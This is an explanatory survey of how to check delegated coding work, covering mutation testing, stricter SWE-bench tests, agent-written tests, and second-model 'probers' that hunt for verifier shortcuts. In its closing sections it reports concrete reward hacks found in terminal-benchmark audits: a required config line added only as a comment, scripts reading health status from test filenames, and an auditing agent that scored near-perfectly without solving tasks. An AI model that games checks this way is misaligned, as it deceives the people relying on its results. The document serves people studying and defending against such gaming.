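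The other 95 bugs had no mutant coupled to them. Just and colleagues reviewed them by hand and concluded that 25 needed a stronger version of an existing rule and 7 needed a new one. They saw no rule that would work for the remaining 63, roughly one in six of all the bugs studied. One of these was in a program that checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them and comparing the product with zero. Because a computer stores numbers with limited size and precision, the product can be computed as zero when neither number is.

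More than half of those 63 bugs (37) came from a wrong or oversimplified algorithm that the programmer later had to rework, so even competent programmers sometimes write code that isn't close to correct. These were honest mistakes, but an agent cutting corners would also hand in a simplified algorithm.

Just and colleagues also generated about 35,000 test suites automatically and found that suites with higher mutation scores tended to catch more of the real bugs. The relationship was usually moderate or strong, and in four of the five programs it was significantly stronger than the relationship between coverage and real bugs caught.

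Four years later, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018). They objected that a bigger suite rejects more mutants and finds more bugs because it contains more tests. They used 231 of the same Java bugs and 68 bugs from four C programs. For each bug, they pooled the developers' tests with automatically generated ones, then drew 10,000 random suites at each of 20 fixed sizes. When suite size varied freely, most correlations between mutation score and bug detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of the same size, they fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

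In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) traced much of the disagreement to the method of drawing tests at random until a set number is reached. Developers instead write a test for a new feature or a bug, and what counts as one test is largely a matter of taste.

There is also a statistical problem. For any one bug, a suite either catches it or doesn't, and a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome can't reach 1. If a share p of the suites catch the bug, and the mutation scores follow a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation is

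r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2π · p · (1 − p))

where z is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the curve above it. This comes to about 0.8 when half the suites catch the bug and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do.

When random suites have a fixed size, p, the share that catch the bug, tends to be close to 0 or 1. For one of the Java bugs, the pool contained 6,068 tests, of which 23 exposed the bug. A suite containing a tenth of the pool has about a 9% chance (0.9^23) of missing all 23. So about 91% of the suites catch the bug, and the correlation can't exceed 0.56 however well the mutation score predicts which ones do. At that suite size, the maximum possible correlation was below 0.1 for 15% of the Java bugs. Four of the eight people who wrote this rebuttal also wrote the 2014 study, so they were defending their own result, but anyone can check the maximum using the formula.

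For someone who wants to improve a set of tests, the two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. Papadakis and colleagues also compared the best-scoring tenth of suites with all suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top tenth improved detection by an average of 11% for the Java bugs and 46% for the C bugs. They found no significant improvement for 93 of the 231 Java bugs and 9 of the 68 C bugs. They also found that fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real bug, which fits the small number of coupled mutants in the earlier study. So writing tests that reject more mutants does find more bugs, but the percentage rejected is a poor measure of how good the tests are.

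### Faults written by language models

A mutation rule can turn "less than" into "less than or equal to", but it doesn't account for mistakes a programmer might make, such as confusing rows with columns. Several of the real bugs that Just and colleagues collected were calls to a wrong but similar piece of code, such as one that looked for the first dot in a name when the program needed the last. They dismissed a rule that replaces every call with every alternative because it would generate an unmanageable number of mutants. A language model can pick the one or two alternatives that a programmer might plausibly have used.

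Wang and colleagues built the SMART system around this. It splits code into chunks, finds similar code in a collection of 130,000 real bugs and their fixes, and shows those examples to the model. They also trained the models on 13,760 mutants coupled with real bugs. In one example, SMART found a past bug that mixed up rows and columns, then made the matching mistake in the new code by using a dataset's number of columns where the code needed its number of rows.

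They evaluated the mutants on 1,991 real Java bugs by checking whether the tests that expose a bug also reject the mutants. The detection rate was 92.6%, compared with 57.9% and 32.0% for two earlier systems that also use language models. A stricter measure compares the tests that fail on a mutant with those that fail on the real bug:

similarity = (tests failing on both) / √(tests failing on the mutant × tests failing on the bug)

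If four tests fail on the mutant, four fail on the real bug, and two fail on both, the similarity is 2/√16, or 0.5. SMART's average was 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the better of the two earlier systems. Its typical mutant imitates the bug more closely than theirs did, but still fairly loosely.

LLMut, one of the two earlier systems, did slightly worse when it showed the model the existing tests than when it didn't. Kiele and colleagues (September 2026) suspect this was because its prompt didn't ask the model to get past the tests. Their own prompt contains the problem statement, the correct solution and the tests, and asks for one subtle fault that passes all the tests. They used two collections of short Python exercises, HumanEval (164 problems with about eight tests each) and MBPP (378 problems with three tests each). To confirm that a mutant was a real fault, they also ran it on a much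 larger set of tests for the same problems, which the model never saw. They counted a mutant as a success if it passed the original tests and failed at least one of the others.

| How the mutants were made | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown the tests | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, not shown the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| mutmut, a rule-based tool | 4.4% | 5.7% |

Each percentage is the share of generated mutants that succeeded. Weaker models did worse, and GPT 4.1 Mini reached only 31.7% on HumanEval even when it could see the tests.

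The experiment also shows that tests can score well with a rule-based tool and still miss faults. On the HumanEval problems, mutmut produced 1,778 mutants that ran, and the original tests rejected 1,473 of them, or 83%, which might well have seemed good enough. Yet for 144 of the 164 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed only a single attempt to find a fault that the tests missed.

Kiele and colleagues then gave the model up to two more attempts, telling it what had gone wrong. With the tests, success on HumanEval rose to 98.2%. Without them, it rose from 12.2% to 83.5%, because the model gradually got the same information from feedback about failed tests. GPT 5.1 Codex Mini was also faster per confirmed fault on HumanEval, taking 36.6 seconds against 54.0 for mutmut, although mutmut makes each mutant far faster.

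One of the researchers sorted by hand the 65 mutants from Gemini 3.1 Pro that passed both the original and the larger set of tests. Only nine were equivalent to the correct solution. Another 49 were real faults that both sets had missed. For example, one problem asks how often one piece of text occurs in another, and no test tries an empty piece of text. The last seven were ambiguous because the problem statement didn't settle what should happen. One exercise asks for three dictionaries (tables that pair keys with values) to be merged without saying which value to keep if the same key appears twice. For those seven, the problem statement needs fixing, because adding a test without changing it would wrongly reject a solution that follows the statement.

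The exercises are short, self-contained functions with few tests, so the success rates probably don't carry over to large programs. Ordinary projects have no second, larger test suite to confirm that a survivor is a real fault, so a person has to judge each one. The prompt also required a subtle bug and ruled out rewriting the function or using arbitrary special values. These limits keep the search near the correct solution and away from stored answers and stubs, which someone delegating a task has most reason to fear.

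### Starting without a correct solution

Every version of the method so far begins with a program known to work. Someone about to delegate the job usually doesn't have one, but there are partial substitutes.

The simplest method is to mutate answers instead of programs. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the correct sorted output is 1, 1, 3, 4, 5. The person delegating the task can damage this output by dropping a number, repeating the 5 or swapping two neighbours, and give each version to the verifier. A verifier that checks only for ascending order wrongly accepts the first two. This method requires no code and works for anything with a checkable result, including a spreadsheet or a report, but it can't reveal faults that affect only inputs the person didn't think of.

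One can also solve a reduced version of the task, such as handling one type of customer or building one page of a website, and mutate that solution. The criteria for the rest of the job will often have the same weaknesses as the criteria tested this way.

A language model can also write the trial solution, but then nobody knows whether that solution is correct. Trail of Bits describes the danger. Suppose a program acts when a priority is 2 or higher, and a mutant that acts only above 2 survives. An agent told to fill the gap may write a test requiring action at exactly 2. If the original program was wrong about that case, the new test requires the bug. In a delegated task, this would turn a false acceptance into a false rejection, because an agent that does the job correctly would fail. The surviving mutant still usefully raises the question of what should happen at exactly 2, as long as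 the answer comes from the person who wants the work and not from the trial solution.

Finally, the person can wait for the agent's submission and mutate it. This shows which parts of the code could change without any test failing, and those are the parts to read before accepting the work. It can't show that the submission is right, and it comes too late to fix the specification before the run.

### Use in companies and on agent-written code

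Google and Meta have both reported good experiences with mutation testing, according to Wang and colleagues. Kiele and colleagues, citing papers from Google, write that computing a mutation score for its two billion lines of code is generally infeasible. The Google work they cite recommends showing developers "productive" mutants, ones that point to something worth fixing, instead of trying to reject every mutant. A few well-chosen surviving mutants are more useful than a precise score. These companies are describing their own practice, which is weaker evidence than the controlled studies, but their advice is consistent with those studies.

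Interest in mutation testing has grown because agents now write tests as well as code. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy that regularly rates programming techniques, put it under "Trial" in April 2026 and raised it to "Adopt" in the next edition. The consultancy's reason is that assistants produce many superficial tests, which increase coverage but check little. Some can never fail, because they contain no check or test a stand-in instead of the real code. Mutation testing exposes these tests, since they pass however the program is changed. The rating is the consultants' opinion and comes with no measurements.

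Thoughtworks also notes that agents can now carry out the procedure themselves by editing the code, running the tests and checking the results. It recommends limiting runs to chosen packages or recently changed code. For a task specification, it makes sense to run the procedure before delegating and to use a different agent from the one that will do the task, because an agent that did both would help decide how strict its own tests are.

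The human time goes into sorting the surviving mutants. Trail of Bits claims that asking an agent to review a filtered list gives "80% of the insights for 1% of the manual work", but that is an estimate from a company promoting its own tools. Its advice on where to look is more useful. Several survivors close together are a strong sign of a bug or an untested feature, while a single changed operator in a minor helper function is probably harmless.

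## How many wrong solutions do real test suites accept, and do stricter tests help the agent?

Mutation testing checks a test suite against deliberately introduced faults. Researchers can also take real agent submissions that passed the tests and count how many are wrong. Much of this work uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, because submissions from dozens of agents are public.

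### Tests written for one fix

The tests in SWE-bench come from the developers of 12 open-source Python projects. Whoever fixed a reported problem submitted the change (a *patch*) along with tests. The patch serves as the reference solution, and the agent never sees the tests.

A developer who already has a fix needs tests that show it works and catch later changes that break it. The tests don't have to distinguish that fix from every other one somebody might try. Suppose a program crashes on empty files and the developer repairs the routine that reads them. One test with an empty file is enough for the developer, who knows the new routine is general. But an agent could pass the same test by adding a line that catches the empty file and leaving the faulty routine alone.

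OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had software engineers review 1,699 of the original tasks in 2024, three to a task, and kept 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives the number of reviewers as 93. The reviewers judged whether the tests were suitable in general, but OpenAI set out to remove faults that make correct patches fail: tests that demand too specific a solution, problem reports that allow several readings, and tests that fail because of the set-up. Its list does not include tests that pass wrong patches, so the "Verified" label is weaker evidence that the tests reject wrong patches than that they accept correct ones.

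In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to stop too, because some tests rejected correct work and models had been trained on the answers. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the reference patch or details of the problem report for some tasks. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The benchmark remains useful for studying tests, but the share of wrong patches may be higher on tasks that were not in any model's training data, since a model that has memorized the reference patch will produce something close to it and pass stricter tests as well.

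### Two ways to make the tests stricter

In 2023, EvalPlus added tests to HumanEval and MBPP, the benchmarks of short exercises also used in the experiments with model-written mutants. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that EvalPlus increased the number of tests 80-fold, and *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that pass rates fell by 15–20%. UTBoost, a 2025 system by some of the people who later built SWE-ABS, used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench and exposed 345 wrong patches that had passed.

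SWE-ABS and PROBE, Li and colleagues' system, go further by making wrong versions of the reference patch and using the ones that still pass the tests to decide what else to test.

SWE-ABS works in two stages. In the first, OpenAI's GPT-5 reads the problem report, the reference patch and the developer's tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any that depend on how the developer happened to write the patch, such as a test that expects an exact error message. An analysis of the code finds the lines that affect the patch or depend on it, and the model adds tests for any of those lines that the existing tests don't run.

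In the second stage, the model writes up to two wrong versions of the patch that pass the existing tests. Language models vote on whether each version concerns the reported problem and whether it behaves differently from the reference patch. If a wrong version passes, the model writes a test to reject it. If a version that behaves the same as the reference patch fails, some test is too narrow and the model loosens it. For example, one task was to make an astronomy file reader ignore capitalisation, including in the word "NO", which marks a missing value. A wrong version recognised "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed because the tests tried only the first two.

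One task asked that Django, a web framework, pass the password in an environment variable when it starts PostgreSQL's command-line program. Environment variables hold only text, so the reference patch converts the password to text first. The developer's test used the password "secret", which is already text, so it did not check the conversion. Yu and colleagues used this procedure to find 25 accepted patches that skip the conversion and fail when the password is a number. One came from the agent then at the top of the leaderboard.

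It is debatable whether that patch is wrong. The request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. But the tool would fail for a site whose password, 12345, was stored as a number, and the developer evidently thought the case worth handling.

PROBE looks for wrong versions first and writes a test only where it finds one. It applies 32 mutation rules to the code around the reference patch, with up to ten attempts for each rule, and asks a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, for ten freer variants. A variant that passes all the developer's tests exposes a gap. The model then compares the variant with the reference patch and writes tests that tell them apart. PROBE keeps a new test only under three conditions:

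1. The test passes on the reference patch.
2. It fails on at least one surviving variant.
3. It still passes after PROBE rewrites the reference patch without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or replacing one kind of loop with another. A language model must also judge that the test checks behaviour and not details of the reference patch.

The third condition removed 302 of 1,316 candidate tests (23%). Without it, PROBE would have kept them because they passed on the one correct patch available.

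### What the developers' tests missed

PROBE found at least one surviving variant for 385 of the 500 tasks (77%). That figure may be somewhat high, because a few survivors could be equivalent mutants that the filters missed. For 211 tasks (42%), PROBE also obtained a test that passes on the reference patch and fails on a variant, which shows that the two behave differently.

Ordinary mutation rules produced survivors for only 50 tasks, while the language model produced them for 380. Over half of the survivors of both kinds changed a condition, such as the one in an "if" statement.

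Li and colleagues sampled 77 of the tasks with survivors and sorted the reasons why the tests had failed to reject them.

| Weakness in the tests | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few inputs | 43 (55.8%) | A fix must pass on several security settings, but the test tries one |
| Some changed paths never run | 15 (19.5%) | A fix changes both a default and a custom behaviour, but the test uses only the custom one |
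| Weak checks on the output | 13 (16.9%) | A function should return page objects, but the test compares only their contents |
| Unrealistic starting conditions | 6 (7.8%) | A password variable may already exist on the machine, but the test always starts without one |

The last example is the same PostgreSQL task in which SWE-ABS found the numeric-password gap. One short test had missed at least two separate requirements.

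Other gaps are in code that uses the repaired function. In another Django task, the reference patch changes how one function encodes special characters in text and adjusts a second function that turns web addresses in that text into links. The agent Trae changed only the first function, and its patch passed because the developer's test checked only that function's output. The patch fails PROBE's test, which runs both functions and checks the final address. People who delegate work often leave the same gap in their criteria, which cover what they asked the agent to change but not what depends on it.

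Yu and colleagues examined 100 patches that the original tests had accepted and their own tests rejected. They classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes that handle the main case but overlook others. Only 14 were wrong data types, boundary mistakes or off-by-one errors, the kinds of error that mutation rules usually introduce. Nothing in these categories suggests that the agents were trying to avoid the work. Most of the patches were wrongly accepted but are not cheap passing solutions, although an incomplete fix comes close when it omits the hard part.

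### How many accepted patches the new tests reject

Yu and colleagues collected the submissions of the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. The original tests had accepted 11,041 patches, and the SWE-ABS tests reject 2,184 of them (19.78%). For 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%), the new tests reject at least one patch that the original tests accepted. The paper describes this as having "strengthened" half the benchmark. The leading agent, Trae with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, falls from 78.80% to 62.20% and from first place to fifth. Scores fall by an average of 14.56 points.

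Li and colleagues applied PROBE's tests to the top ten agents and report that the share of tasks solved fell by "4.2%–9.0%". These are percentage points, since each agent attempted 500 tasks and the tests rejected between 21 and 45 of its patches. In total, PROBE's tests rejected 329 patches, roughly 8.5% of those the original tests had accepted.

Eight agents appear in both studies. Some of their scores, as a percentage of the 500 tasks, were:

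| Agent | Original tests | With SWE-ABS tests | With PROBE tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trae with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 62.2 | 72.4 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 65.4 | 71.4 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 61.2 | 68.8 |
| EPAM AI with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8 | 63.8 | 69.4 |
| Trae (earlier version) | 75.2 | 58.0 | 66.2 |

Over all eight, the average fall is 14.6 points with SWE-ABS and 7.2 with PROBE. The order also differs, as live-SWE-agent with Gemini ranks ahead of Trae with Doubao under SWE-ABS but behind it under PROBE.

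Neither study isolates the cause of the difference, but their designs suggest one. SWE-ABS writes extra tests whether or not it has found a wrong version that survives. Its initial tests, written before the coverage step or any mutants, affected 190 tasks and lowered the average score by 10.34 points. Adding tests for unexecuted lines raised these figures only to 198 tasks and 11.30 points, and the second stage raised them to 251 and 14.56. PROBE can add a test only after finding a surviving variant, and it added tests for 211 tasks. PROBE also discards suspicious tests, while SWE-ABS tries to repair them, and it uses a smaller model. The number of mutants doesn't explain the gap, because PROBE makes far more of them.

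Harder tasks don't seem to come with better tests. Yu and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where the best agent solves 45.89%, and scores fell by an average of 16.46 points. This is only loosely comparable to the 14.56-point drop, because they chose only tasks that at least one agent had passed, which excluded tasks where scores couldn't fall.

### How far to trust a rejection

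A stricter test can also be wrong. Both systems use the reference patch to define correct behaviour, so when the problem report doesn't specify what should happen, a new test may enforce a choice that the developer happened to make.

SWE-ABS has two automatic protections, a step that loosens narrow tests and a set of versions that behave like the reference patch and so should pass, but they did not catch every test that was too narrow. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks where a test still depended on details of the reference patch. They corrected those tests by hand before computing the scores above. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but it is the share of tasks affected, not the share of rejected patches that were correct.

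Leaving out the 53 tasks whose tests people first had to repair lowers the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, and the average fall from 14.56 points to 11.22. Those tasks therefore account for almost a quarter of the rejections. The lower figures are a sensible cautious estimate, and even by that estimate the original tests accepted many wrong patches.

Li and colleagues took a random fifth of PROBE's rejections (66 patches), and two members of the team checked each patch by hand. They report that all 66 were invalid, although elsewhere in the paper they mention one ambiguous case. Even if PROBE was wrong to reject that patch, a sample of this size suggests that fewer than about 7% of all its rejections are mistaken. An independent check could find more mistakes, because the reviewers belonged to the team that built PROBE and judged patches partly by comparing them with the reference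 patch.

A rejection by PROBE is therefore better supported than one by SWE-ABS, but PROBE probably misses more wrong patches. Li and colleagues also ran UTBoost on the same ten agents. It rejected 129 patches, only 14 of which were among the 329 that PROBE rejected. If most of UTBoost's rejections are right, over a hundred wrong patches passed PROBE's tests. Even on the 211 tasks with new tests, the test suites execute only about 52% of the lines in the functions the patches changed, up from 41%.

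SWE-ABS takes only about 18 minutes and $2.50 per task, but it needs the reference patch, which a delegator usually lacks. Someone without one can still use the table of weaknesses as a checklist and ask whether the criteria cover more than one input, every path the change affects, the full form of the output and an untidy starting state.

### Does a stricter test change what the agent delivers?

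Both studies regraded finished patches and showed that the original tests had accepted wrong ones, but neither reran an agent with better tests to see whether its work would improve. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) runs that experiment, with tests that the agent can see while it works.

The tests in question are *bug reproduction tests*, which a program writes from a problem report before anyone has a fix. Researchers usually accept such a test if it is a fail-to-pass test, failing on the broken code and passing on the repaired code. The study's example is a bug in SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, which left out the brackets around certain denominators and so printed formulas with a different meaning. The reference patch repairs the check at fault. A wrong patch leaves the check alone and simplifies the formula beforehand, so that the problem doesn't show. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* compares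 three tests for this bug:

- A *rigorous* test requires the exact correct output for two formulas. It accepts the reference patch and rejects the wrong one.
- A *lax* test requires only that the output differ from the known wrong output. It accepts both patches.
- A *misaligned* test requires the simplified formula. It accepts the wrong patch and rejects the reference patch.

All three tests fail on the broken code, so that run alone doesn't distinguish them. Running them on the reference patch reveals the misaligned test but not the lax one.

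A language model writes 280 patches per bug that are meant to look plausible but be wrong, so that tests can be classified in bulk. Some prompts give only general instructions. Others ask for a patch that hides the symptom, repairs only part of the fault, handles only the test's own input, or substitutes a similar but incorrect operation. Each patch is then run against the generated test and the developer's test.

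| | Patch passes the developer's test | Patch fails the developer's test |
|---|---|---|
| **Patch passes the generated test** | α: both accept | β: only the generated test accepts |
| **Patch fails the generated test** | γ: only the generated test rejects | δ: both reject |

The measure that matters is the share of patches in the cell β, where the generated test accepts something that the developer's test rejects:

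laxity rate = β / (α + β + γ + δ)

If 70 of the 280 patches fall in that cell, the laxity rate is 0.25. A fail-to-pass test counts as lax if its rate is 0.202 or more and as rigorous if it is lower. The study chose 0.202 because it is the median, so the two groups are equal in size. The misaligned group contains every generated test that isn't a fail-to-pass test, so besides tests that reject the reference patch, it may include some that pass on the broken code.

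The experiment used one repair agent, OpenHands with GPT-5-mini, and tests from four generators. The agent tried to fix each bug once without a test and once with each available test. A bug counted as fixed if the agent's patch passed the developer's tests.

| Test given to the agent | Attempts | Fixed without it | Fixed with it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% | +8.5 |
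| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% | 0.0 |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% | −3.6 |

With a rigorous test, the agent failed about a quarter less often. A lax test made no difference on average, although it meets the usual fail-to-pass standard just as well. The change column is a better measure of a test's effect than the success rates. The low rates in the bottom row are mostly due to harder bugs, since the agent already did badly on them without any test.

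The gap between rigorous and lax tests appeared with all four generators, and it stayed between 5.6 and 8.5 points as *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* varied the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.5. The order of the three classes is more certain than the size of any one change. Each attempt ran only once, and the paper's per-generator results average about −5.5 for misaligned tests and −0.8 for lax ones, which doesn't match its headline numbers.

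A larger doubt is that the developers' tests both define which generated tests are rigorous and decide whether a bug counts as fixed. A generated test that agrees with them gives the agent information about what the grading will check, which may account for some of the gain. Some of the extra fixes may also be wrong patches of the kind that SWE-ABS and PROBE reject. Repeating the experiment with their stricter tests for grading would show how much of the 8.5-point gain remains.

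For someone writing criteria, knowing that misaligned tests harm an agent is as useful as knowing that rigorous tests help it. An agent given a wrong example of the expected output will work towards it. If the writer isn't sure of the exact answer, a loose criterion will mislead the agent less than a guess would. But the loose criterion will still accept wrong work at the end, so it is better to settle the answer before delegating.

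### When one agent writes both the test and the fix

People who delegate programming often ask the agent to write the tests as well. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* measured what happens when OpenHands with GPT-5-mini writes a test and a fix in the same session. On 433 bugs, it fixed 61.7%, only 3.0 points more than when it wrote no test. The outcomes were:

| | Fix right | Fix wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
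| **Test right** | 233 | 80 | 313 |
| **Test wrong** | 34 | 86 | 120 |
| **Total** | 267 | 166 | 433 |

Here a "right" test is a fail-to-pass test. If errors in the test and the fix were independent, both would be wrong in

(166/433) × (120/433) = 10.6%

of cases. The observed share was 86/433, or 19.9%, which is 1.87 times as high. When the test was wrong, so was the fix in 72% of cases. When the test was right, the fix was wrong in 26%.

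The study's explanation is that the agent misreads the problem report and carries the same mistake into both its code and its test. An agent that believes prices should round down will write code that rounds down and a test that expects it, so the test will pass. But some bugs are harder than others, and hard bugs lead to wrong tests and wrong fixes even when different programs write them.

The earlier experiment gives a rough estimate of how much difficulty contributes, because its tests and its test-free fixes came from separate sessions. The agent failed on 55.5% of the bugs with a wrong test and 31.6% of those with a right one, so the test and the fix were both wrong about 1.4 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Difficulty may therefore account for around half of the excess when one agent writes both, and a shared misreading for much of the rest. The estimate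 is crude because the two experiments cover slightly different sets of bugs and one of the four test generators used the same model as the repair agent.

The 80 cases with a correct test and a wrong fix are a separate problem. The agent stopped because its test passed on its fix. The test would also have passed on the reference patch, but it was too lax to catch the wrong fix. Someone who received this work would see a passing result and could read the test carefully without finding anything wrong with it.

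A passing test written by the agent that wrote the fix is therefore weak evidence that the fix should be accepted. Such tests are still useful because they catch crashes and slips, and the agent's tests were right more often when it wrote them alongside a fix than when it wrote tests alone. But at least one acceptance criterion should come from another source. A few worked examples from the person who wants the result would be enough, since they don't depend on how the agent read the task.

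Changing the order of work also helps. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* presents CoHarden, a system in which the agent must write a test for the visible symptom before it may touch the code. The agent then writes a fix and a revised test together. A language model makes up to 12 wrong versions of that fix, and the system runs both the new test and the previous one on them. If more than 20% of all the wrong versions fail the previous test but pass the new one, the system goes back to the first test and the agent tries again. The process stops once the test has changed without becoming laxer by that measure, or after five rounds.

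| Version of the system | Bugs fixed | Right tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test and fix together, no other measures | 61.4% | 72.7% |
| Test first, no checking rounds | 61.0% | 82.6% |
| Checking rounds, test not written first | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Both | 69.4% | 78.9% |

Neither measure helped much alone. Writing the test first produced the most valid fail-to-pass tests in the table but did not fix more bugs, so the share of such tests is a poor predictor of how many bugs get fixed. Five rounds of ordinary self-revision reached only 63.8%, so the gain probably did not come just from extra attempts.

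The gain was similar with stronger models. Compared with writing the test and the fix together, the full system raised the share of fixed bugs from 70.0% to 76.2% with GPT-5.4 and from 70.8% to 78.7% with Claude Opus 4.5. It also raised the cost per bug with both models, from about $14 to $18 for Claude Opus 4.5. All of these results concern Python bug fixes, and a bug again counts as fixed if the developers' tests pass.

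CoHarden needs no reference patch, so it is closer to ordinary delegation than SWE-ABS or PROBE, but the same agent still writes both the test and the fix. The gains level off after about three rounds, and *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* suggests that the test and the fix may have adapted to each other by then. If the agent misread the request at the start and never reconsidered, a mutant of its fix can't reveal the error, because the test and the fix are based on the same misreading.

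## Can a second model find a way to pass without doing the work?

Mutants stay close to a correct solution, so they rarely resemble an empty list or a table of stored answers. To look for submissions like those, the person delegating can give the task specification to a second model, the *prober*, and tell it to find the easiest submission that passes without doing the task.

### Listing shortcuts and building them

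The light form of the probe is a single message. The prober reads the instruction and the acceptance criteria, then lists submissions that would meet every criterion without doing the job, starting with those that take the least effort. The person who wants the work decides whether each one would pass and whether that would matter. This form needs no verifier program, so it also works for a report or a spreadsheet.

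Some shortcuts can be found by reading the criteria alone. Zhong and colleagues describe a task in which a service on a server had to wait for its data disk before starting. The verifier searched the configuration file for the line that causes the wait, and an agent added that line as a comment, which the system ignores. Anyone looking for loopholes in the criterion "the file must contain this line" could think of that without running anything.

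Other shortcuts depend on details that the specification leaves out. A second task asked for a script that reads raw diagnostic data from disks and reports on each disk's health. The test files had names containing words like "healthy" and "failing", so an agent wrote a script that ignored the data and used the filenames instead. A prober given only the written instruction would not have had these filenames.

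In the full form of the probe, the second model works in a copy of the agent's environment, builds the submission and runs the verifier on it. This shows whether the submission passes, whereas some of the guesses in a list of possible shortcuts will be wrong. The copy should be isolated, because a model told to get past a check may change files that other work depends on.

Zhong and colleagues start the full probe by adding a short note to the ordinary task instruction. In it, they tell the prober to find the easiest way to fake a pass instead of solving the task normally, and warn that a legitimate solution does not count. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, an October 2026 paper by an overlapping team, uses a longer prompt that describes the prober as an authorised tester in an isolated sandbox and requires it to repeat a shortcut to confirm that it still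 scores. If the prober finds nothing, it must stop and report that rather than complete the task. This last rule also suits the light form, since a model that has to return a list may fill it with entries that would never pass.

Both teams built systems that alternate between probing the verifier and repairing it. In each round the prober gets up to three attempts, and after a failure it sees a summary of what it tried and the verifier's output. With a small model, the October system cost about $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task for up to 15 rounds of probing and repair, although that estimate omits some calls to the judge. A few probing attempts on one task would cost less.

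### The audits of terminal benchmarks

In a June 2026 audit of five collections of terminal tasks, Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in 16% of the tasks. They used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as probers, which could see the instruction and the environment but not the verifier's code. The verifier passed 4,848 of their runs. A language model judge classed 75% of those as shortcuts and the rest as honest solutions.

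Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) began *Terminal Wrench* with over 40,000 runs, about 22 per task, and a judge found at least one shortcut in each of 395 tasks. They then ran more attempts on those 395 and checked some of the results by hand, which left 331 confirmed tasks. The 4,848 passing runs come from this second stage. The 75% therefore applies to tasks already suspected of having shortcuts, and the rate over all the tasks would probably be lower.

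The October paper reports the same 4,848 passing runs and the same 3,632 shortcuts among them, but many more tasks with a shortcut.

| | April 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks examined | 1,860 | 1,968 | 1,860 |
| Shortcut runs | 3,632 | 3,632 | 3,632 |
| Tasks with a shortcut | 331 | 323 (16%) | 409 (22%) |
| Of these, from SETA | 241 | 238 | 238 |
| Of these, from the four Terminal-Bench collections | 90 | 85 | 171 |
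| Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks with a shortcut, out of 89 | 14 | 13 | 47 |

The two totals cover the same pool of tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 shares 88 tasks with the original Terminal-Bench, and another collection shares 20 with it. Removing these 108 duplicates from 1,968 leaves 1,860. The June percentage divides a count without duplicates by the total that includes them. Dividing by 1,860 instead gives 17.4%.

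The rise from 323 to 409 is harder to explain, and the October paper gives no reason for it. SETA, a large set of automatically built tasks, contributed 238 both times, so all 86 additional tasks come from the Terminal-Bench collections. The 3,632 shortcut runs can't explain the rise, because in April they covered only 331 tasks, and even the first-stage list had only 395. Either the October count uses other runs or a different standard, or one of the papers contains an error.

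The lower count is easier to check because Bercovich and colleagues published the tasks and runs behind it, though a higher count would not be surprising with newer models. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, somewhere between a seventh and a half of the tasks had a shortcut that a model could find without seeing the tests. The benchmark has since changed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) notes that version 2.1 revised 28 of the 89 tasks after community review, and Terminal-Bench fixed 19 tasks in version 4.0.

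BenchJack is an auditing agent that reads a benchmark's evaluation code. In May 2026, it reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task, and it found 219 distinct flaws (Wang, Li and colleagues, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, 2026).

### Deciding whether a pass was a shortcut

The prober may have done the task despite its instructions, so a pass doesn't show that it took a shortcut. The second stage of the audit shows how much this varies between models.

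| Prober | Shortcuts | Honest solutions | No pass | Honest share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,119 | 1,027 | 316 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,018 | 151 | 495 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,495 | 38 | 630 | 2% |

Without a judge, someone using Opus 4.6 would have mistaken nearly half of its passes for loopholes. Closing them would have meant rejecting correct work.

The audit's judge received the record of the run, the score and the verifier's output. Under its instructions, it could not label a run both honest and a shortcut, and it had to distinguish clear exploits from borderline cases. In the October repair system, a similar judge had to prioritize the verifier's output over the prober's account. That is sensible, since a prober told to find a shortcut has a reason to describe whatever it did as one.

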